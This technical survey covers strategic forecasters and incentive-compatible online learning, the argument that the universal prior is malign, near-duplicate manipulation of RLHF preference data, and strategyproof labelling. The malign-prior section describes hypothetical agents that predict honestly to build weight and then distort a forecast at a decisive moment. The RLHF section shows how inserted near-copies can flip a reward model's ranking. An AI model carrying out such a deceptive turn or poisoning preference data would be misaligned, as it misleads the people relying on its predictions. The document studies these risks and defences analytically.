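Roughgarden and Schrijvers assume that each forecaster wants the highest expected weight after the current event. They consider rules that multiply a forecaster's weight by a factor f(p, r), which depends only on that forecaster's report and the outcome. Under such a rule, honest reporting maximizes a forecaster's expected weight exactly when f is a proper scoring rule. Algorithms with this property are *incentive-compatible*, the forecasting counterpart of the strategyproof rules for labellers in a later section. Multiplicative weights with squared loss already has this property, so a designer who is free to choose squared loss doesn't need a different algorithm.

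Absolute loss is harder, and it matters because FiveThirtyEight mainly used it to rate pollsters at the time. Suppose two forecasters with equal weight believe that an event has probability 0.49 and 1, respectively. Their average belief is about 0.75, but under absolute loss they report 0 and 1, which gives the learner a tie.

Such distortions can raise the loss of a learner that must answer yes or no to each event from about twice that of the best forecaster, which it can guarantee when forecasters are honest, to about four times. Suppose that over T events one forecaster always reports 0, the other always reports 1, and every outcome is the opposite of the learner's answer. The learner's loss is T. Exactly one forecaster is wrong each time, so the better of the two is wrong at most T/2 times. But whenever a forecaster was wrong, they might have believed the other outcome almost equally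 likely, which makes their true loss only about 1/2. If they were certain whenever they were right, the better forecaster's beliefs have a total loss of at most about T/4.

Changing the update to a strictly proper rule helps. With one such rule, the spherical rule, the learner's long-run loss is at most 2 + √2 (about 3.4) times that of the best forecaster's beliefs. A learner that may answer with a probability can reduce this factor to 2.62 by using a rule based on squared loss. Neither figure is close to the factor of 1 required for vanishing regret.

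The obstacle is that the learner now sets the weights using squared loss, but its own performance is measured by absolute loss. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent has an absolute loss of 0.5 on every event. A forecaster who is always certain and is right half the time has the same absolute loss on average. Under squared loss, the cautious forecaster loses 0.25 per event and the other loses an average of 0.5, so the cautious one gains weight despite being no better by absolute loss. If the cautious forecaster then becomes confidently wrong while the other is always right, the learner follows the wrong one until the weights have adjusted.

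Roughgarden and Schrijvers extend this argument to all strictly proper rules and conclude that no incentive-compatible rule of the type they study achieves vanishing regret under absolute loss. Allowing dishonest reports does not help either, at least if reports change continuously with beliefs or if some higher belief leads to an equal or lower report. The abstract states the result for any algorithm, but the proof covers only updates in which each forecaster's factor depends on their own report and the outcome, so a different kind of update might still succeed.

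The results above are worst cases. In a simulation with ten forecasters who switched between being well and badly informed, the standard update's absolute loss levelled off at 15 to 20 per cent above the best forecaster's. The incentive-compatible rules were within 5 per cent of the best forecaster's loss after 2,000 events.

### When forecasters want a larger share

A forecaster's influence depends on their share of the total weight, so doubling every weight benefits nobody. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, therefore assume that forecasters want the largest expected share of the weight at the next event, and show that honest forecasting is then not always the best strategy under multiplicative weights, even with squared loss.

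Suppose one forecaster believes the chance of rain is 50 per cent, and nine others, with equal weight, all report 0. If it rains, the nine lose a lot of weight, so each unit of weight the tenth forecaster keeps makes up a larger share of the total. The tenth therefore gains more from scoring well when it rains than when it doesn't. With η = 0.5, they maximise their expected share by reporting about 62 per cent. That report is 12 points above their belief, but it raises their expected share only from 12.57 to 12.66 per cent.

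To fix this, Freeman and colleagues borrowed from *wagering mechanisms*, in which people bet on the quality of their forecasts and the pool pays out exactly what they put in. Each forecaster bets a fraction η of their share πᵢ, and the new share is

new πᵢ = πᵢ(1 − η(ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)), where ℓ̄ = Σ πⱼℓⱼ is the average loss weighted by share.

Suppose two forecasters have shares of 0.6 and 0.4 and losses of 0.1 and 0.5. The average loss, weighted by share, is 0.26, so with η = 0.5 their new shares are 0.648 and 0.352. These add up to 1 without the rescaling that had rewarded dishonesty. A forecaster's new share also falls linearly with their own loss, so they maximise their expected share by minimising their expected loss, which under a proper loss means reporting honestly.

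The regret bound has a short proof. The best forecaster's share starts at 1/K and can never exceed 1. If Lₜ is that forecaster's loss minus the average at event t, then

1 ≥ (1/K) × (1 − ηL₁)(1 − ηL₂) … (1 − ηL_T).

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − x) ≥ −x − x² when x ≤ 1/2, gives

R = −Σ Lₜ ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT.

Setting η = √(ln K / T) makes the right-hand side 2√(T ln K). This has the same order as the best possible bound for general losses with honest forecasters, so ensuring honesty increases the bound by at most a constant factor here.

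The learner's regret is higher if it consults only one forecaster per event. Freeman's group obtained regret of order T^(2/3)(K ln K)^(1/3) in that case by sometimes choosing a forecaster completely at random. A follow-up, *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024), also restricts the learner to updates that are linear in the loss.

Freeman and colleagues tested their method on a FiveThirtyEight contest in which the public forecast American football games. Of the 15,702 people who took part in the 2018–19 season, 302 forecast all 267 games. The researchers repeatedly drew groups from these 302 and ran each algorithm on the same forecasts. Their method and multiplicative weights had nearly identical regret. Both did worse than Hedge, an algorithm that multiplies weights by e^(−ηℓ). Hedge can exploit the shape of squared loss but does not guarantee honest forecasts.

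The test was useful because the theoretical bound is weak over a single season. For five forecasters and 267 games, the bound allows a regret of about 41, or 0.16 per game, while a learner that always predicted 50 per cent would have a loss of only 0.25 per game. But the test measured only how the new update affects accuracy when reports stay the same, so it could not show whether forecasters would have reported more honestly under it.

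### Contests and forecasters who plan ahead

A forecaster who cares about later events can sometimes gain by misreporting even under Freeman's update, although the gains in the group's examples were tiny. Planning ahead matters most in a contest with a single prize at the end. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one event whose true probability is 50 per cent. Alice reports 50 per cent, Bob 90 and Charlie 10. Alice is by far the best forecaster but cannot win, because Bob scores higher if the event happens and Charlie scores higher if it doesn't. If she reported 0 or 100 per cent, she would win half the time. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, admitted to skewing their predictions.

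An earlier mechanism called ELF removes this incentive with lotteries. For each event, it awards one point at random, giving better forecasts a better chance, and the forecaster with the most points wins. The lotteries add a lot of noise, because even a perfect forecaster among n wins a given point with probability at most 2/n, against roughly 1/n for each of the others. By Frongillo and colleagues' bounds, about 1,520 events are enough to find, with 95 per cent confidence, a forecaster among 100 honest ones whose accuracy is within 0.1 of the best. For ELF, the bound is about 444,000 events.

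Their alternative is to accept reports that are nearly honest. Many standard learning algorithms use *regularisation*, which limits how much any single report can change the result. Frongillo's group proved that, under suitable regularisation, any report further than a small distance γ from a forecaster's belief is strictly worse for them than some other report, whatever mix of later events they care about. The learner's regret against the forecasters' true beliefs is still of order √T.

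*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) achieves exact honesty for such forecasters with an online version of the lotteries. Its regret is of order √(TK), up to a logarithmic factor. For 100 forecasters (K) and 10,000 events (T), √(TK) is 1,000, while √(T ln K) is about 215. The result also assumes that forecasters believe the events are independent of one another. Election forecasters usually don't, because polling errors in one state tend to recur in similar states.

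### Choosing several forecasters

A contest may reward the best five forecasters instead of one. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (Sadeghi and Fazel, 2023) studies a learner that picks m of K forecasters for each event. The learner could treat every possible group as a single forecaster and apply Freeman's update, but with 100 forecasters it would have to track about 75 million groups of five.

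One of their algorithms instead adds random noise to each forecaster's total loss and picks the m forecasters with the lowest results. If the noise has a suitable distribution, such as the Laplace distribution, a forecaster's best report is close to their belief. This guarantee fails with Gaussian noise, the usual choice. The algorithm's regret is of order √(T ln(K/m)). Another algorithm runs m copies of Freeman's update, each of which picks one forecaster. It is exactly incentive-compatible, but its regret is larger by a factor of roughly √m. It also works when the learner needs only one member of the group to be right, but its regret is then measured against a fraction of the best group's value, between 63 and 100 per cent.

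The two algorithms performed similarly on forecasts of 284 football games from the 2022–23 season. However, the guarantee of near-honesty is loose over so few games. With 100 forecasters and groups of five, it allows a forecaster's best report to differ from their belief by up to about 26 percentage points. Sadeghi and Fazel simulated misreporting by adding random errors of up to that size, but deliberate exaggeration might not cancel out as random errors tend to.

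The results in this area differ in what they assume:

| Work | Loss | What forecasters want | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughgarden and Schrijvers | Any bounded proper rule; the impossibility concerns absolute loss | Higher weight after the current event | Partly covered |
| Freeman and colleagues | Any bounded proper loss | Larger share at the next event | Not covered |
| Frongillo and colleagues | Squared loss | Selection at any later events | Not covered |
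| Sadeghi and Fazel | Squared loss | Selection at the next event; the noise method allows later ones | Not covered |
| Komiyama and colleagues | Any bounded strictly proper loss | Selection at any later events, with independent beliefs | Not covered |

Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that a group cannot gain by misreporting, but they measure the gain by adding up each member's expected weight according to that member's own belief. A group that can share its winnings afterwards can still gain. Suppose two forecasters believe 30 and 70 per cent. Whether or not the event happens, their squared losses add up to 0.58 if both are honest and 0.50 if both report 50 per cent. Agreeing to report 50 per cent is therefore certain to raise their combined weight, and they can divide the gain with side payments. The same agreement works against Freeman's update if the two have equal shares and there is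 at least one outsider to take weight from. The learner's average forecast may not change at first, but the learner can no longer tell which of the two is better informed.

### One wrong forecast at the right moment

A forecaster could also build up weight by reporting honestly for years, then use it by giving one false forecast on an event that matters to them. They would lose weight afterwards, but that won't deter them if they no longer need it. A regret bound limits the total damage but not when it happens.

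The same problem arises in a theoretical model of prediction that uses the *universal prior*, which weights all computable hypotheses by simplicity. Each hypothesis is a program that makes predictions, and an n-bit program starts with a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ. After each observation, the learner multiplies every program's weight by the probability that the program assigned to what happened, which is a multiplicative update based on log loss. No computer can carry out the full calculation, so the model serves mainly as an ideal to compare practical methods against.

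Its guarantee is simple to derive. Suppose the true hypothesis μ has starting weight 2⁻²⁰. The mixture M is a weighted sum of all the hypotheses' probabilities, so for any sequence of observations x it satisfies M(x) ≥ 2⁻²⁰ μ(x). Taking logarithms to base 2,

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + 20.

The mixture's total excess log loss is therefore at most 20 bits, however long the sequence is. The mixture could reach that limit by assigning probability 1/2 to each of twenty events to which the true hypothesis assigns probability 1, or by assigning a probability of about one in a million to a single such event.

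A rival hypothesis may determine which of these happens. Suppose a rival has starting weight 2⁻¹⁰, 1,024 times that of the true hypothesis. If the two make the same predictions for a million observations, the ratio of their weights remains 1,024 to 1. Suppose the rival then gives zero probability to an event that has probability 1 under the true hypothesis. If no other hypothesis has much weight left, the mixture gives that event a probability of about 0.1 per cent. Its log loss on the event is about 10 bits, well within the bound. The rival then loses all its weight, but someone may already have acted on the forecast.

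### The argument that the universal prior is malign

In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior would contain rivals of this kind and give them a lot of weight. A short program can simulate a whole universe, because simple laws can have complicated results, and intelligent beings might evolve in some of these universes. If they discovered that their physics was very simple, they could infer that their universe has a high weight in the universal prior and that someone elsewhere might be using that prior to make decisions. To influence those decisions, they would work out what data the prior was probably being used to predict and make part of their universe reproduce it. Once they had gained weight, they could change the output when an important decision depended on it.

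Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, restated the argument using the analogy of a version of the programming language Python in which every letter must be typed ten times. For most tasks, the shortest program would use one awkwardly typed command to run ordinary Python code, which would bypass any safety features of the new language. Similarly, the shortest program that predicts our observations might simulate another universe and its inhabitants.

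Xu estimates that a universe based on Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid of cells that switch on and off, might take about 16 bytes to describe, including a starting pattern and a rule for reading off the output. One with intelligent life might take 10 to 1,000 bytes. Its inhabitants could ignore universes they had no hope of influencing, which Xu guesses would multiply their weight in the others by a million to a billion. Concentrating on important decisions might multiply it by another thousand.

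Together, those factors are worth only 30 to 40 bits, while Xu estimates the program's size at anywhere from 80 to 8,000 bits. These estimates are too rough to determine whether such a program would outweigh an honest description of our world. But Xu also estimates that the relevant observations contain about a million bytes of information. If the true hypothesis were that long, the bound would allow eight million bits of excess loss, which is too much for it to offer any protection in practice.

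Several objections concern whether simulated beings could exert any control:

- **They cannot observe the output.** The critic in *Response to What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like* argues that nothing inside a simulated universe reveals which part of it the program reads out, so its inhabitants could only guess. Christiano replies that they could write the same message in many likely places. An honest hypothesis faces a similar problem, since it has to locate one particular camera in a whole universe.
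- **Turning malign makes a program longer.** A program that predicts well and then switches seems to need extra code for the switch. Xu answers that the code need only describe the universe, because the decision to switch comes from its inhabitants.
- **Their influence might cancel out.** Different civilisations would want different things. Xu replies that the simplest one might dominate, or that they might bargain or take turns.
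- **The calculation might be too expensive.** In a 2024 discussion, *Am I Confused About the Malign Universal Prior Argument*, the objection is that the beings must understand the prior well enough to control it with less computing power than it takes to use it. A reply there is that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem differ widely in efficiency.

The most substantial objection, in my view, comes from a reviewer of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. With enough data, the mixture is guaranteed to predict as well as the best program in any computable world, so hypotheses that keep distorting their predictions eventually lose their influence. But nobody can calculate how much data is enough. The guarantee also fails when the world reacts to the predictions, as it does when they guide important decisions, because a world that contains the ideal predictor is not computable.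 The reviewer concludes that the danger depends on the setting as well as the prior.

People also disagree about how much the universal prior matters to the argument. Xu allows that the problem might be irrelevant in practice because the prior is so hard to compute. Another reviewer thinks the problem would affect any sufficiently powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations and treats its hypotheses as direct predictions of its own observations. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, also thinks the argument doesn't depend on the universal prior. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, came to take the argument more seriously because the prior doesn't account for the predictor being part of the world, but still has many reservations. The timing problem follows from the mathematics, but whether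 simulated civilisations would exploit it remains speculation.

### Asking for help when hypotheses disagree

Xu suggests penalising programs that take a long time to run, which would count against simulated universes, or choosing the version of the prior unpredictably so that nobody could prepare for it. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) instead describes a learner that imitates a person and asks that person what to do when its leading hypotheses disagree.

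The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis gives it. Suppose one hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, and another gives them 60 and 40. The learner takes the first action with probability 60 per cent and the second with probability 10 per cent, and asks the person the remaining 30 per cent of the time. As long as the true hypothesis is among the leaders, the learner never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the person would. A malign rival can then make the learner ask more often, but cannot make it take a bad action. Cohen and colleagues proved that the questions become rare over time.

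The drawback is the number of questions. In the simplest case, every hypothesis predicts each action with certainty. If the true hypothesis has a starting weight of 2⁻²⁰, the learner has to consider every hypothesis with at least that weight, and there can be about a million of them. Each question eliminates at least one, so the learner never makes a mistake but may ask about a million questions. Halving the true hypothesis's starting weight doubles this limit but adds only one bit to the limit on log loss.

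The learner could ask less often by ignoring hypotheses with low weight, but then it might ignore the true one. A commenter on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that confidence thresholds in general have this problem, because a system that pauses at every disagreement will always be pausing, while one that leaves a margin lets the malign hypotheses win if they have far more weight. The method also needs a trustworthy person who can answer, which is possible when the question is what that person would do next, but not when it is whether it will rain tomorrow.

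## Near-duplicate answers in preference data

No later event shows which of two chatbot answers was better, so developers ask labellers to compare answers and train models on their choices. Whoever supplies the answers can influence what a model learns without changing any labeller's opinion, for instance by adding a near-duplicate of an existing answer.

### From comparisons to a chatbot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually works in three steps:

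1. The developer collects pairs of answers to the same question, and a labeller picks the better answer in each pair.
2. The developer fits a reward model r, which gives every answer a score. It fits the Bradley-Terry model as Arena does, with σ(r(y) − r(z)) as the probability that a labeller prefers y to z, where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).
3. The developer trains the chatbot to give high-scoring answers without moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

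*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in the ideal case, the third step multiplies the chatbot's old probability of giving answer y by a factor proportional to e^(βr(y)), where r(y) is the answer's reward. The number β controls how strongly the training pushes towards high rewards. If β is 10 and one answer's reward is 0.16 higher than another's, the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's grows about fivefold.

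According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the rejected answer in a preference pair may come from the same model as the preferred one, an earlier version of that model, a deliberately adversarial generator or human writers. The source of the rejected answer determines which distinctions the reward model can learn.

### A copy that reverses the order

Suppose a question has three candidate answers. Seventy per cent of labellers rank them a, b, c, and the other 30 per cent rank them b, c, a. Answer a then beats each of the others 70 per cent of the time, so its average chance of beating another answer is 0.70. Answer b beats a 30 per cent of the time and always beats c, so its average is 0.65.

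A supplier now adds a reworded copy of c that every labeller likes as much as the original. Answer a's average stays at 0.70 because a also beats the copy 70 per cent of the time. Answer b always beats the copy, so its average rises to (0.3 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 0.77. The rewards below are fitted assuming unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally common and c's reward set to zero.

| Answer | Average wins, without copy | Reward, without copy | Average wins, with copy | Reward, with copy |
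|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.70 | 1.82 | 0.70 | 1.61 |
| b | 0.65 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 1.87 |
| c | 0.15 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 |

Seventy per cent of labellers still prefer a to everything else, but b now has the highest reward. If β is 10 and the chatbot originally gave a and b equally often, training would make a about five times as likely as b without the copy, but b about 14 times as likely as a with it.

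The supplier does not even need a copy. Suppose the developer draws pairs at random, and let wₐ, w_b and w_c be the answers' shares of the data. If an answer's comparison with itself counts as a tie, b's average minus a's is

0.3w_c − 0.2(wₐ + w_b),

which is positive whenever w_c is above 0.4. The copy raised the share of c and its variants from a third to a half, and including c itself more often would have had the same effect. This can also happen by accident. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models tend to produce a few main answers in many different wordings.

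### Why the fit counts average wins

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the standard fit ranks answers by their average wins, as the Borda count does in voting. As on Arena, each answer's predicted wins at the best fit equal its actual wins, provided there is no penalty on large scores:

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y beats z),

where both sums run over the other answers z. Adding a tie between y and itself adds one half to both sides. The left side then becomes the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so an answer with more wins must have a higher reward.

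The proof assumes unlimited data, uniformly random pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Halpern and colleagues give a version for unequal sampling. They also describe a result about restricted reward models, which compute all their scores from the same parameters. Such a model can depart so far from this ranking that it puts y above z even if every labeller prefers z.

A copy would do no harm if all labellers shared one scale of quality and differed only by the random noise that the Bradley-Terry model assumes, because the fit would then recover that scale whichever answers were present. In the example, a beats b and c equally often, which implies that b and c have equal scores, but b always beats c. No set of scores can match all three win rates, so the fitted scores are a compromise between them, and extra answers change that compromise.

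Siththaranjan and colleagues call the underlying problem *hidden context*: information that affects a labeller's choice but is not an input to the reward model. They imagine an assistant for students applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. The comparisons show that most users prefer other content, but not how much the grant matters to the rest.

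They also studied real data in which some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, a reward model trained on both kinds of judgement scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for a model trained on harmlessness alone. Their alternative estimates a range of scores for each answer and ranks answers by the low end of that range. The better of two versions reduced the rate of harmful choices from 25 to 13 per cent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68 to 66 per cent. The method can reveal disagreement, but it still learns from whichever answers the supplier provides.

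Averaging each answer's reward across labellers would avoid the problem, because adding a copy of c does not change anyone's reward for a or b. But comparisons do not provide enough information to calculate that average. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove this in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* with pairs of populations like these. In the first, everyone's reward is 0.69 higher for b than for a. In the second, half the people's reward is 6.9 higher for b, and the other half's is 0.69 higher for a. Labellers in both populations choose b over a about two-thirds of the time, but b's average lead is 0.69 in the first and about 3.1 in the second.

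Direct preference optimisation has the same problem, even though it skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, showed that it also ranks answers by average wins. In their example with two equally common types of labeller, raising a third answer's share of the data from 2 to 4 per cent reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data. They found the same sensitivity in rankings calculated from a survey of 5,101 people about buying an electric car, where shifting a fifth of the sampling probability among the four possible responses changed which one came first.

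### Robustness to approximate clones

Voting theorists call a voting rule *independent of clones* if adding a duplicate candidate does not affect the outcome. Procaccia and colleagues adapted this idea to reward models. They represent each answer as a point in space, for example by its *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text. An *approximate clone* is an answer very close to an existing one.

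A fitting method is *robust to approximate clones* if, for every menu M and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding an answer x′ within ε of some x in M has two consequences:

- the rewards of x and x′ differ by at most δ;
- no answer already in M changes its reward by more than δ.

The definition applies when the observed win rates match those of the whole population. With less data, a copy can legitimately change the rewards, because comparisons involving it add information about the labellers.

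Regularised maximum likelihood, the standard fit with a small penalty on large scores, fails this test. Procaccia and colleagues prove this with a population in which 40 per cent tend to prefer a to b to c, 30 per cent c to a to b, and 30 per cent b to c to a. If each answer's comparison with itself counts as half a win, a has 1.59 expected wins, b has 1.50 and c has 1.41. When an exact copy of c is added, b leads with 2.14 to a's 2.04. The highest reward therefore moves from a to b, so the reward of a or b, or both, must change by a fixed amount. The copy is at distance zero from c, so no choice of ε can prevent this.

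A developer can merge exact copies before training, but a supplier can avoid this by replacing one adjective with a synonym. Even without such edits, language models rarely repeat an answer word for word.

### Weighting answers by the space around them

Procaccia and colleagues' solution gives less weight to answers in crowded areas. The weight w(y) is the share of the whole answer space that lies closer to y than to any other answer on the menu. The *weighted maximum likelihood estimator* then chooses the rewards that minimise

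−Σ w(y)w(z) P(y beats z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) Σ w(y) r(y)²,

where the first sum runs over pairs of answers and λ > 0 sets the size of the penalty. This fit ranks answers by their *weighted* average wins, Σ w(z) P(y beats z). If the answers are evenly spread, all the weights are equal and the ranking is the same as under the standard fit.

Suppose a, b and c each start with a weight of one third. If self-comparisons count as ties, a has a weighted average of (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.7)/3, or 0.63, and b has (0.3 + 0.5 + 1)/3, or 0.60. A copy right next to c shares c's third of the space, so both averages stay practically the same and a remains ahead. It doesn't matter how the two divide the weight, because the labellers treat them alike.

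The proof that the estimator is robust follows the same reasoning. Adding a close enough copy barely changes the total weight in any area, and labellers judge the copy almost exactly as they judge the original. The loss therefore changes very little, and because it curves upwards around its minimum, the rewards that minimise it can move only slightly. The proof assumes that labellers' rewards change gradually across the space.

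The bound on the change in rewards is proportional to √ε, so making the bound ten times smaller requires a copy 100 times closer. The permitted distance also depends on the menu and shrinks as the smallest weight shrinks. Halpern and colleagues restate the definition with a single ε for all menus, which is a stronger guarantee than the original proof provides.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the standard and weighted fits on descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance. A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated labellers with three different sets of tastes. One dataset of 1,000 comparisons used the three topics, and another added "restaurants" as a near-duplicate of food. Under the standard fit, the extra topic moved the highest average reward from romance to art. Under the weighted fit, the average rewards stayed roughly the same.

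The experiment shows that the effect can occur with neural networks and simulated judgements, but the researchers gave the labellers the same circular pattern of tastes as in their proof. They say the test does not show how common the problem is in practice. The theory also assumes many comparisons of every pair of answers, whereas a newly generated answer often appears in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar answers first, which again requires a way to decide what counts as similar.

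### Getting around the weights

The guarantee covers only copies that the chosen measure places close together. Suppose the answer space is a line from 0 to 1, with a at 1/6, b at 1/2 and c at 5/6, so each has a weight of one third. A supplier rewrites the copy of c so its embedding falls at 0.65, but labellers still judge it exactly like c. Everything above 0.575 is now closest to c or its copy, which gives the two a combined weight of 0.425, above the 0.4 that b needs to win. If the measure responds to style as well as content, a supplier may be able to do this by changing only the style.

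The developer also has to define the whole answer space. In the main Paris experiment it was a cube in the embedding space, and most points in such a cube probably don't correspond to any answer that anyone would write. Other choices of answer space gave similar results, but only for that one question.

Another weakness is how weight is split between an answer and its near-copies. In one of Procaccia and colleagues' own examples, adding a near-copy cuts the original answer's weight from 0.375 to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395. The split makes no difference if labellers' judgements of the two answers match exactly. With limited data, though, the reward model would learn about answers like these almost entirely from comparisons involving the copy. In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) object that near-identical items can get very different weights, and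 warn that carefully made copies could take all the weight from the originals.

Local voting is a proposed way to weight items, mainly for combining similar tasks in a benchmark. Every point within distance r of at least one item has one vote, which it splits equally among all items within r. Near-identical items therefore get nearly equal weights, and adding a very close copy of an item barely changes the weights of items at least 2r away.

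Copying an item reduces the weight of other items that are only moderately similar to it. A point within r of both x and z counts as half a vote for each, but after someone adds a copy of x, the two versions of x together get two thirds of that vote and z gets one third. Using these weights in the reward fit would therefore not generally preserve Procaccia and colleagues' guarantee. Someone must also choose the distance measure. In the method's simplest version, the number of random samples per item grows roughly with the square of the number of items, so it suits a benchmark with dozens of tasks better than preference data with many thousands of answers.

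Neither kind of weighting stops a supplier from inserting a new answer. Suppose the supplier adds d, which differs from c in content but does equally well against a and b. If the four answers have equal weights, c and d together have half the total weight, and b wins again.

Procaccia and colleagues' interpretation of their estimator is a partial defence of this outcome. The weighted fit approximates what the standard fit would give if the data contained every possible answer, so a new answer adds information about a part of the space that the existing answers did not cover. This defence is persuasive if the developer samples answers impartially, but much less so if a supplier with a preferred winner decides which parts of the space to fill.

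### Using majorities instead of averages

Many developers replace split judgements with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues note that the fitted model then ranks answers by the Copeland rule, which counts majority wins. In the 70/30 example, a beats every other answer by majority, so neither the copy of c nor the new answer d can displace it. In Procaccia and colleagues' population, the majorities form a cycle in which each answer beats one other. Because b beats c, copying c gives b a second win and puts it first.

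A *maximal lottery* handles such circles by choosing an answer at random, with probabilities set so that no other mixture of answers would be preferred on average. The method always chooses an answer that beats each of the others by majority. Exact copies do not affect the method, but Halpern and colleagues warn that approximate copies can, however close they are. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) develops a version that compares AI models and takes several groups' preferences into account. Adding a model that is indistinguishable from an existing one, or strictly worse, does not affect this version's result.

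Majority rules also have a drawback. In the 70/30 example, they always choose a, even though 30 per cent of labellers rank it last and nobody ranks b last. A developer might reasonably prefer b as a compromise, but under the standard fit the choice between a and b depends on how many versions of c the supplier included.

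## Labellers who misreport what they prefer

Labellers can change what an algorithm learns by reporting preferences they don't have. Suppose a developer asks three labellers how formal a chatbot should be, on an open-ended scale, and they want 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If the developer takes the mean, honest reports give 0.53. The third labeller can report 2.0 instead, which raises the mean to (0.2 + 0.5 + 2.0)/3 = 0.9, the value they want. If the developer takes the median, the result is 0.5 whether the third labeller reports 0.9, 2.0 or 200.

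### The median and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

As with the hospitals' alarm threshold, the median is strategyproof here because a false report either leaves it unchanged or moves it further from what the labeller wants. This requires *single-peaked* preferences, meaning that each labeller has one favourite value and likes the result less as it moves away from that value in either direction.

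The median costs some accuracy if the developer cares about squared error. For reports y₁, …, yₙ with mean ȳ and median m,

Σ(yᵢ − m)² = Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² + n(ȳ − m)².

The mean and the median are never more than one standard deviation apart, so using the median instead of the mean can at most double the squared error. In the example, the error rises only from 0.247 to 0.250. But if 51 labellers want 0 and 50 want 1, the median gives a total squared error of 50, compared with about 25 for the mean.

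Most choices are harder than picking a point on a line. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, concerns rules that pick one winner from voters' rankings. Suppose at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order. If the rule is strategyproof, meaning that no voter can ever gain by misreporting, then one voter is a dictator, whose favourite always wins. The theorem doesn't apply to the median, because single-peaked preferences exclude some rankings: nobody with such preferences ranks both 0.2 and 0.9 above 0.5. It also doesn't apply to a majority vote between two options. Choosing at random gives only limited help, because a strategyproof random rule must be a lottery over rules that each either have a dictator or only ever choose between two fixed options.

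### Labellers who supply numbers

*Incentive compatible regression learning* (Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, 2010) extends this reasoning to regression, which fits a function that predicts numbers. One of its examples is the fashion company Zara, which forecast demand partly from store managers' requests. The managers' pay depended largely on their own stores' sales, and researchers who studied the system believed that managers often requested more stock than they needed.

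In the model, the inputs are public and each labeller controls the labels of some of them. Each labeller wants the fitted function to be as close as possible, on average, to their own true labels.

If each labeller has only one input and the learner picks the function with the smallest total absolute error, no labeller can gain by lying. Lying together doesn't help either, since any joint lie that helps one member of a group hurts another. This holds for any convex set of functions, such as all straight lines, provided the learner breaks ties by a suitable fixed rule. The learner loses no accuracy, measured by absolute error.

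Minimising squared error can reward labellers for exaggerating. If two labellers want 2 and 0 and the learner fits a constant, the result is 1, but the labeller who wants 2 can get it by reporting 4. This works because a label pulls harder on the fit the further away it is, whereas under absolute error every label pulls equally hard. Dekel and colleagues proved that a labeller can gain by lying under any convex loss whose slope grows without limit, unless the functions the learner chooses from are flexible enough to fit every combination of labels.

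A labeller with several inputs can gain by misreporting even under absolute error. Suppose the learner fits a constant, labeller 1 has true labels 1, 1 and 0, and labeller 2 has 0, 0 and 1. Three labels are 0 and three are 1, and the tie-breaking rule picks 0. If labeller 1 instead reports 1, 1 and 1, the learner picks 1, which matches two of labeller 1's true labels rather than one.

Dekel's group proposed a remedy, *project-and-fit*, that makes this change for every labeller. The learner fits a function to each labeller's data separately, replaces the labels with that function's values, and then fits one function to all the new labels. Labeller 1's labels automatically become 1, 1 and 1, so labeller 1 gains nothing by lying. When the functions are constants, or lines through the origin with one input variable, the method is group strategyproof and its total absolute error is at most three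 times the minimum. No strategyproof method without payments can guarantee a smaller factor.

Both of those cases involve a single adjustable number. If the line may also have an intercept, project-and-fit no longer prevents labellers from gaining by misreporting. Suppose labeller 1 has labels 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 4, and labeller 2 has 1 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 2. Honest reports give the line y = x/4, with an average error of 0.625 for labeller 2. By reporting 1 instead of 0 at x = 2, labeller 2 changes the fit to y = 1 and reduces that error to 0.5.

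More can be done when each labeller has only one input. *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* presents a family of group strategyproof methods, called generalised resistant hyperplanes, that work for any number of input variables. The idea is easiest to see with a *resistant line*. The learner splits the inputs into a left group and a right group, each with an odd number of inputs, and picks the line that has as many labels above it as below it in each group.

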